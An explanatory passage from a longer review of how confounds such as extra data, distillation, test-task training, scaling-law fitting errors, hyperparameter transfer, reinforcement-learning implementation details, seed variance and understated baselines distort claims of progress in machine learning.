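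Antoun and colleagues trained a second ModernBERT on a French collection that was more than three times as large as the first model's and filtered for quality. Both models trained on a trillion tokens, so the first went through its smaller collection between three and four times. The second model improved faster early in training, but the final scores were mixed. Accuracy on sentence pairs rose from 83.28% to 83.66%, while the scores for finding names and classifying reviews fell slightly. Antoun and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks are too easy to show the benefit, or that extra data now brings little. Another possible explanation is that repeating decent text a few times does little harm.

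Extra data made a clearer difference to ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues trained the same networks with and without pretraining on 14 million images, more than ten times the size of the standard ImageNet training set. Pretraining added 0.8 points for the smallest of four networks and 1.5, 2.0 and 2.3 for the larger ones. The differences between ConvNeXt and Swin at equal size were mostly smaller than these gains. However, the pretraining also involved about 3.5 times as many training examples, counting repeats, as the ordinary ImageNet training run. The gain therefore reflects the combined effect of data and training length. Like the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, it changes with network size.

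### Data made by other models

The data may also carry the abilities of another model. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". For an input *x*, the student minimises

−Σ *p*_teacher(*y* | *x*) × log *p*_student(*y* | *x*)

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*. Suppose a photograph of a husky has the label "dog", and the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "wolf" 0.25. The ordinary label tells the student only that the answer is "dog", while the teacher's output also shows which mistake would be reasonable. With synthetic data, the teacher writes whole examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text.

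Both methods make it harder to attribute the student's performance, because part of it comes from the teacher's data and computing power, which a table of the student's own training data and computing power leaves out. For example, Bello and colleagues reached 86.2% on ImageNet with an updated ResNet that also trained on 130 million images labelled by a network. When Wightman and colleagues compared recipes for ResNet-50, they excluded results obtained with distillation or network-generated labels to isolate the effect of the recipe.

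The transfer can be less direct. Antoun and colleagues built their filtered French collection by having Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, label documents by quality. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to select the text. Llama's labels shaped the selection, although it generated none of the training data. Crediting a later gain to "better data" would be correct, but another laboratory could not reproduce that gain from the raw web text alone.

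### Training on the test task

Some training data raises a benchmark score mainly by giving the model practice in that kind of question. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions leak into the training text. Adding thousands of school mathematics problems to the pretraining data breaks no rule and may make the model better at mathematics. But comparing that model with an older one that had no such practice gives little evidence about which architecture or objective is better.

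Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task" in 2024 and proposed adjusting for it by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing. Suppose an old model scores 40% on a benchmark and a new one scores 55%. If they score 60% and 61% after the same fine-tuning, differences in their earlier training on the task explain 14 of the 15 points. When the researchers applied this adjustment to open language models, the lead of newer models over older ones with similar pretraining compute largely disappeared.

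The adjustment needs suitable training examples, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time instead. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, before the adjustment and much more similarly afterwards. If both sets measure the same skill, this is indirect evidence that the procedure removes differences in familiarity. However, the rankings could also converge if the extra training obscured real differences between the models.

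The raw score matters more to someone who will use a model as it is, because the practice the model has already had is useful, but the adjusted score is better for judging whether a new architecture or objective improves learning. This distinction is especially important for methods that select pretraining text by its resemblance to benchmark questions. Higher scores show that the selection worked, but not that the same text would help with tasks the selection didn't target.

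### Fifteen years of speech emotion recognition

If each new architecture improved on the last, newer models should do better when all are rerun on the same data. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) compares 43 audio models trained to recognise emotions in speech. They range from small networks that use a 2009 set of hand-designed sound features to recent transformers. One dataset contains recordings of German children from a 2009 competition, and the other is a large collection of English podcasts. A model's score is the share of recordings it identifies correctly, calculated for each emotion and then averaged so that common emotions don't dominate.

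When every model used the same hyperparameters, the year of publication barely predicted the score. The rank correlations were 0.12 and 0.09 on two versions of the children's task and 0.05 on podcasts, where 1 would mean that newer models always did better. The confidence intervals ran from about −0.3 to 0.4, so a moderate trend in either direction is still possible. On the two-way version of the children's task, which separates negative from other emotions, a network using sound features from 2010 came second out of 43.

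But many of the low scores came from failed training. On podcasts, ten of the 43 models scored exactly 25%, which is what guessing among four emotions would give. Six of the ten were transformers from 2020 or later, and the researchers suspect that the learning rate was too high for some of them. One version of Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI, failed in this way on podcasts but came fourth on the two-way children's task. The weak correlation with year may therefore reflect the shared settings more than the architectures.

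Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then tuned the five best models for each dataset. On podcasts, tuning raised one transformer from 57.0% to 62.4%, more than most of the gaps between the leading models before tuning. On the two-way children's task, the best score was 71.7%, compared with 70.3% for the winner of the 2009 competition and 71.2% for a combination of its top entries. The researchers deliberately picked the best settings on the test data, so even this small improvement is an optimistic estimate, and it could be due to chance. CNN14, a convolutional network, fell from 69.2% to 67.2% after tuning, although the settings tried included its original ones with longer training.

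Newer models appear to do better on podcasts. Before tuning, the top four were all transformers pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, and the best models using hand-designed features were well behind, at about 50%. The top model had an unfair advantage because it had already been trained to rate emotions on a scale using an earlier release of the same podcast collection, which is a case of training on the test task. The other three had no such training, so their lead of roughly five to seven points over the older networks is better evidence of progress. That lead reflects their pretraining data as well as their architecture, since the networks built on hand-designed features had no comparable pretraining.

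## Gains that change with the size of the model

A gain measured at one model size may be larger, smaller or absent at another. Pretraining on extra images helped large ConvNeXt networks more than small ones, and some Transformer modifications that showed no clear benefit at 1.2 billion parameters did better at 3 billion. To find out how a gain changes with size, researchers have to train models of several sizes, and the result depends heavily on how they measure size and how well they tune each run.

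### Four meanings of equal scale

A comparison "at equal scale" can mean equal parameters, equal training tokens, equal running time or equal FLOPs (arithmetic operations), and these can rank the same two methods differently. For example, a dense network uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts network sends each token through only a few of its parts. Training takes about six FLOPs per token for each parameter in use. Suppose these two invented runs reach the same loss:

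| | Dense network | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 million | 1 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 400 million | 200 million |
| Training tokens | 10 billion | 15 billion |
| Training FLOPs | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Running time | 10 hours | 12 hours |

The dense network is more efficient in parameters, tokens and hours. The mixture of experts needs a quarter fewer FLOPs but takes longer because its hardware spends more time moving data. Tokens matter to a team that is short of text, and hours matter to one that rents GPUs by the hour. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that researchers may mislead readers, perhaps unknowingly, by reporting only the measures on which their model looks good.

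### The gain as a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain compares recipes by FLOPs, as most studies of scaling do. It is usually given as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function, *f*(*C*), defined so that the new recipe with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as the old one with compute *C*. If *f*(10²⁰) = 4, the new recipe needs only 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to match an old run of 10²⁰.

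Whether *f* changes with *C* depends on how fast each recipe improves. The loss of a well-trained language model typically falls as a power of compute towards a floor, *E*, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly:

old loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

new loss = *E* + *B* × *C*^(−*b*)

Setting the old loss at *C* equal to the new loss at *C*/*f* and solving for *f* gives

*f*(*C*) = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*b*) × *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

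If the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. For example, with both exponents at 0.1 and *B* 10% smaller than *A*, the gain is about 2.9×. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. With *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.1, the gain is proportional to *C*^0.2, so it rises by a factor of 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute.

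A recipe with a better exponent can also be worse at small scale. Suppose the two recipes in the last example are equally good at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The gain is then 6.3× at 10²² FLOPs but only 0.4× at 10¹⁶, where the new recipe needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. Researchers who tested it only at 10¹⁶ FLOPs would probably discard it.

### LSTMs and Transformers at small scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes with model size. They trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million, using 40 tokens per parameter. To choose learning rates, they tried eight rates at each of 11 widths in short runs and fitted a curve to the best rates. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

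The modern Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. The advantage grew because the Transformer's loss falls faster with compute, with a fitted exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. Reducing the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 takes about 100 times as much compute with an LSTM but only about 27 times as much with a Transformer.

The refinements made to the Transformer after 2017 hardly changed the slope. The "Retro" Transformer, which reverts four of them, had an exponent of 0.089. Taken literally, the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would raise the gain from these refinements by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 80% over a millionfold increase. By comparison, a single tenfold increase nearly doubles the gain in the LSTM result. Switching from AdamW to SGD also made little difference to the slope, although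 the SGD runs were less stable.

These experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows within the range tested, but much weaker evidence about large models. Even the 29× figure seems to depend partly on extrapolation beyond that range. An LSTM with 20.5 million parameters and 40 tokens per parameter uses about 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at several times that amount.

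Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360× at the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, by extrapolating tens of thousands of times beyond the largest run. To test how much this estimate depends on the difference between the two exponents, they kept the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and made the difference 25% smaller or larger, which gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical margins on the exponents are only about 0.001, but they reflect how well a line fits the points and exclude any error in the tuning behind those points.

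### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Slopes fitted to small models have misled researchers before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law for dividing a compute budget *C* between parameters and training tokens. They found that the best number of parameters grows as *C*^0.88, or as *C*^0.73 after a correction for batch size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that it grows as *C*^0.5. With ten times the compute, the best model under the corrected Kaplan law is 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as many tokens, while under Hoffmann's law both increase by a factor of 3.2.

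The Kaplan law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues used their own law to train Chinchilla, which beat larger models trained with similar compute. They suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong by not matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the Kaplan result on two text datasets and then changed one part of the method after another, in more than 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table shows the exponent for the best number of parameters after each step.

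| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, approximately | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| + count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| + shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| + decay the learning rate to fit each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Same, without decay but with tuned optimizer settings | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates, which understated the total by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. They also used a learning-rate warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters should train on only 100 million tokens, so small models needed extra tokens to finish the warmup. The batches of about half a million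 tokens were also too large for small models, because at that size the best ones trained for only a few hundred steps.

Hoffmann's explanation accounts for little of the gap. Decaying the learning rate moved the exponent by only 0.03, and Porian and colleagues matched Hoffmann's exponent of 0.5 without any decay. Decay did lower the loss, and by more at larger scales, so a change can be well worth making even if it has little effect on how to divide the compute budget.

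The order of the corrections seems to matter little here, though it can affect how much credit each one gets. Porian and colleagues found that on RefinedWeb, tuning the optimizer settings after correcting the warmup and compute count lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.497, a change of 0.105. With the old warmup and compute count, tuning lowered it from 0.835 to 0.717, a change of 0.118.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count, which excluded the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters but under 5% of one with a billion. They used Hoffmann's fitted loss formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range and excluded embeddings from the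 count. The resulting exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's corrected 0.73. When they trained five real models of up to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with embeddings excluded.

Both studies find that the counting was wrong and that learning-rate decay was a minor factor, but they differ on how much the counting error explains. Pearce and Song's simulation includes models with as few as 790 parameters, where embeddings matter most, and leaves out the faulty warmup. Porian and colleagues trained models closer in size to those that shaped Kaplan's result, and also reproduced the uncorrected exponent, so their estimate of how much each cause contributed is probably more accurate.

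All of these errors are large for small models and shrink as models grow, so they tilted the line instead of just shifting it. The same can happen when researchers compare two architectures. Suppose a method's loss above the floor is really 2.0 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 1.6 at 10¹⁸, which gives an exponent of 0.048. If poor tuning adds 0.2 to the small model's loss and nothing to the large one's, the exponent appears to be 0.069. That error of 0.021 is nearly as large as the measured difference between the LSTM and the Transformer, and it makes the badly tuned method appear to scale better.

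The gain from correcting the law also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's corrected law. By their formula, the waste is almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs the developer uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary.

### Small models are harder to tune

Porian and colleagues found that tuning lowered the loss a great deal at small compute budgets but hardly at all at larger ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Small-Scale Experiments* by training models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

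At those rates, a researcher needs 37 random trials to have a 95% chance of finding a near-best setting for the smaller model, but only 10 for the larger one. With four trials each, the chance is 28% for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. Giving every model the same few trials therefore leaves the small ones worse tuned, which can distort the measured slope of the gain against model size. Searching a narrower range around good defaults would raise these chances.

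Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law in their small models when they tried only 4 settings at each size, and they could not estimate one reliably with 16. The law was visible with 64 settings, and their estimate of it was accurate with 256. The way parameters were counted mattered much less than the number of settings. This is consistent with Pearce and Song, because a curve can predict loss well under several definitions of size even though each definition implies a different split between parameters and tokens.

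The result casts some doubt on the LSTM comparison, in which Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each width and left the other settings fixed. However, they took their Transformer settings from earlier tuned work. The Transformer's exponent of 0.093 also falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but there is no such check for the LSTM.

Small experiments are still attractive because they need so little compute. If parameters and tokens grow together, compute rises with the square of model size, so one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or about 65,000 at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues took advantage of this to revisit where a Transformer should normalise its signals. The original design normalises after each layer's main operation (post-norm), and most modern ones normalise before it (pre-norm).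 They tried 128 settings for pre-norm at each of three sizes, and up to 512 for post-norm.

Pre-norm was easier to tune and reached lower losses across the sizes tested. For larger models, the prediction depends on an assumption about the loss floor, *E*. If both designs have the same floor, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, post-norm eventually overtakes it on the fitted curves. Small models are too far from the floor to show which assumption is right. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data and spread apart further out. They therefore advise against choosing a method by its extrapolated loss, and give more weight to results near the data and to how easily each method can be tuned. They also limit their approach to changes in the model, because changing the training data can break the link between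 loss and ability.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Trying 256 settings on a very large model is impractical, so developers tune a small one and carry the settings over, but copying them directly often fails. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a simple image network shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the network's width grew from 256 to 8,192.

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up *n* weighted inputs. A step of AdamW changes each weight by about the learning rate, η. If these changes line up with the inputs, their effects add up, and the unit's output moves by an amount proportional to *n*η. In a network four times as wide, the output then moves four times as far. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, compensates by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width. It doesn't change the embedding layer's learning rate, because that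 layer looks up one row of numbers per token and adds nothing up. It also changes the starting values of the last layer and the scaling inside attention.

*Tensor Programs V* used μP to carry settings from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-Large and from a 40-million-parameter model to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Both large models beat the published results for their originals. Tuning took as much compute as one pretraining run for BERT-Large, but only 7% of one for GPT-3. These results show how much the original models could have gained from better settings, as RoBERTa had shown for BERT.

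μP itself is a bundle of changes, and researchers have since taken it apart. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, identified four differences between μP and a standard setup and tested all 16 combinations. One difference, the higher learning rate for the embedding layer, gave nearly all of the benefit. In their standard setup, that rate shrank with width along with all the others, which made training unstable.

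Their standard setup already divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, so the experiment does not test that rule. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*. They measured how well the weight changes align with the inputs and found that μP's assumption about this alignment holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide and narrow networks need updates of the same size relative to their weights. Weight decay provides this if its strength, λ, rises as the learning rate, η, falls, so that ηλ stays constant. They conclude that μP mostly acts as an extra warmup, and they could largely replace it with a longer explicit warmup.

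Width is only one part of scale, since larger models usually train for longer and in larger batches. *Tensor Programs V* reported, with some caveats, that settings also carry over across training length and batch size, but *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need a lower peak learning rate even with μP. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, added rules for the other dimensions, such as doubling the learning rate when the batch is four times as large. With these rules, settings tuned at 50 million parameters worked without further tuning in a run with about 600 times as much compute.

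Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tuned each type of layer separately. At 50 million parameters, a model with one shared set of settings had to train 2.3 times as long to match a separately tuned one. The speedup from separate tuning fell to 1.32× at the larger scale. This fits the finding that large models are less sensitive to their settings, although imperfect transfer could also have reduced the gain.

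Another approach is to measure the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a formula to it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that the best rate falls by about 40% when parameters grow tenfold and by about 22% when training tokens double. Zhou and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the formula's learning rate gave better benchmark scores than μP's at both sizes. Separate rates for the embeddings and other parts brought no benefit, in contrast to the results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues. But the models were compared after training at a constant learning rate following warmup, and the optimizer experiments showed that a final decay can change a ranking.

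Comparing an old and a new method at large scale requires a reliable rule for each on how to transfer hyperparameters from small models to large ones, as Qiu and colleagues found with Muon's speedup. Researchers have spent years developing such rules for transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little on how to scale LSTMs. They acknowledge that extensive tuning at every size might improve the slope of the LSTM's scaling curve.

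## Reinforcement learning: implementation details, random seeds and understated baselines

In reinforcement learning, results vary far more between seeds than ResNet-50's accuracy did, because the network learns from the consequences of its own actions rather than from a fixed set of examples. The network, called a policy, assigns a probability to each action it could take. It takes one and receives a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected.

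A policy's behaviour determines what data it learns from next, so small chance differences between runs can grow. In Swimmer, a simulated creature is supposed to learn to swim, but early in training a policy can earn a modest reward by curling up and flailing. It then collects more examples of flailing, while a luckier run with the same settings learns to swim.

### Ten runs of one algorithm

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured this variation on simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a running task, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (*p* = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so some splits will look uneven by luck, but researchers who run each method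 five times are relying on one such split. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

The choice of software mattered even more. With the same hyperparameters, TRPO scored 1,939 on HalfCheetah in its inventors' original code, 834 in a second codebase and 205 in a third. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the third codebase scored highest, with 2,828 against 2,674 and 1,303. Researchers comparing a new method with TRPO could therefore get a weak baseline through their choice of codebase alone.

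The default settings also didn't work for every network size. PPO, a successor to TRPO, scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah with a small policy network, but −1,180 when Henderson and colleagues used a larger one without adjusting the other settings. The best algorithm also depended on the task. DDPG, another method, scored about four times as much as TRPO on HalfCheetah but about half as much on Hopper.

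### PPO against TRPO

PPO later became the standard algorithm for many tasks, including training language models on preferences. Its inventors presented it as a simpler and better version of TRPO. Both algorithms use the ratio

ρ = π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*)

which compares the probability of action *a* in situation *s* after and before an update. Both try to maximise the average of ρ*A*, where the advantage *A* is how much better the action turned out than expected. Large updates are risky because the data came from the old policy. TRPO therefore limits the average difference between the old and new probabilities, while PPO maximises the average of

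min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

PPO clips its objective so that, with ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in one round brings no further gain in the objective. Researchers widely credited this clipping for PPO's success.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO code also contained at least nine changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards, normalises what the policy observes, starts the weights in a special way and lowers the learning rate during training. The TRPO baselines had none of these. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested both algorithms with and without the code details, training at least 80 agents for each score:

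| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO + code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without code details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

PPO beats TRPO on all three tasks, but most of its lead comes from the code details. On Hopper, switching from TRPO to PPO without the details adds 99 points, and adding the details then adds 371. The order of these two changes matters more on Walker2d, where the details add 557 points to PPO but only 259 to TRPO. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, attributes 408 of PPO's 501-point lead on Walker2d and 397 of its 470-point lead on Hopper to the details, more than 80% on both tasks. On Humanoid, the details' share is 288 points, which exceeds the whole 220-point lead because the share from switching algorithms is negative.

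Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm makes no significant difference once the implementation details are the same. The Humanoid scores contradict this, since TRPO with those details beats PPO by 224 points and the confidence intervals are far apart. Some of that lead may come from tuning, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO and gave it an extra schedule, but took PPO's details from existing code.

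They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the best implementation details for that version. Compared with standard PPO, it scored about the same on Humanoid (831 against 806), slightly lower on Hopper, and clearly lower on Walker2d (2,867 against 3,292). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes PPO with and without clipping as indistinguishable, which is too strong for Walker2d. Clipping also doesn't limit updates as intended. At the start of each round ρ is 1, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, whose size depends on the learning rate and the slope. In the experiments, the largest values of ρ regularly exceeded the limit.

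The survey cites two later studies of such details. One trained 250,000 agents and traced most of the variation to three choices, all among the nine in the PPO code. The other listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari games. According to the survey, the most consequential detail is how the code handles time limits. If the code treats a time limit as a natural ending, it records zero future reward for a robot that was still running well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the implementation is part of the algorithm.

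### Thirty questions

Since late 2024, much of this research has moved to reasoning in language models. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO, the most popular algorithm, keeps PPO's clipping and computes the advantage of answer *i* by comparing its reward with the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

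If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Papers often report the result on AIME, an American mathematics exam with 30 questions a year. One question is worth 3.3 points. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is

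√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

which is 9.1 points for *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 30. Two such models tested on separate sets of questions would have a standard error of 12.9 points on the difference. It is smaller when both take the same exam, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. Getting the error for one model down to 1 point would take 2,500 questions.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. Models choose their words partly at random, and scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points across 20 random seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same test on different computers moved them by up to 8 points, and changing the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2% to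 17.7%.

Averaging many runs removes only part of this uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs gives a standard error of 1.5 points. But the formula gives a total error of 8.26 points for one run. About √(8.26² − 4.8²) = 6.7 points of error must therefore come from which 30 questions were on the exam, and more runs can't reduce it.

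Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with the same software and hardware, suitable settings for each model, and ten runs on the small tests. These are some of the averages, with each starting model above the models trained from it:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| → Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
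| → FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| → DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| → Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| → Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe DeepScaleR as the only model in its group with robust gains, but FastCuRL did nearly as well. It scored one question lower than DeepScaleR on the 2025 AIME and about the same or higher on the five other tests. The gains were larger for models that had not already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. Open Reasoner Zero beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model on five of the six tests.

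Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on written solutions worked more reliably than reinforcement learning. But larger models wrote those solutions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of learning from a larger model.

The retest covers one trained copy of each model, so it does not show how much scores vary between training runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation between training seeds on a programming test was 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and no more than 0.5 for models with 32 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) reports 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 on one with 125. These scores vary much less than those on HalfCheetah, perhaps because a language model already behaves sensibly when reinforcement learning starts. However, in *Thinking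 in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed ranged over 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change the researchers tested.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that reinforcement learning can improve a model's math accuracy even when the rewards are coin flips. The advantages from such rewards average out to zero, so they should teach the model nothing useful. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and scored it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding only certain wrong answers by 24.1, coin flips by 21.4, and rewarding any answer written in a box by 13.8.

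The wrong and random rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. Many researchers had tested new reward methods only on Qwen models, and when Shao and colleagues tried two of those methods on other families, the gains mostly disappeared. A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence for a new reward, since a random one might have done nearly as well.

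### Understated starting scores

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting models' scores reported in seven prominent papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official figures and those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly.

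For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting score on MATH-500 was 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards* and 64.3% in the retest. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. But this calculation mixes two ways of testing, and better settings might also have raised the trained models' scores, so the true gains could be larger.

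Prompts alone can produce a gain of the same size. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without training. Much of the gain from training may therefore come from better use of the test's format. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method should at least beat the score achieved by fixing the prompt and the answer parser.

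The cleanest check is to rescore the original and trained models' answers in the same way. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) did this for models trained on mathematics and tested on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Evaluation programs often look for the answer in a box. The original model may write "The correct answer is B" and get no credit, while the trained model gets credit for putting the same B in a box. On a set of science questions, the gain was 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted, but 9.8 points when answers in the text also counted.

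Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain on these multiple-choice tests came from format. When separate language models read the answers, the estimate was 77%. The effect was almost absent in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. It was also close to zero on free-form mathematics, where the original and trained models both boxed nearly all their answers, so Lyu's result doesn't justify dismissing gains in mathematics.

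### Memory, habit or strength

Researchers disagree about what causes the random-reward gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test published after Qwen's release, it completed none of the problems this way. They then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

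That is strong evidence of contamination in MATH-500, but weaker evidence that contamination explains the whole gain, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Memorization may also have helped Oat-Zero, which was trained from the same Qwen model and gained 7.3 points on the 2024 AIME but only 0.1 on the 2025 exam. When given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones.

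Shao and colleagues instead point to clipping, which limits how much a word's probability can rise in one round. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Even random rewards may then strengthen what the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found such a bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two equally good actions. GRPO came to favour whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic algorithm from 1992, did not.

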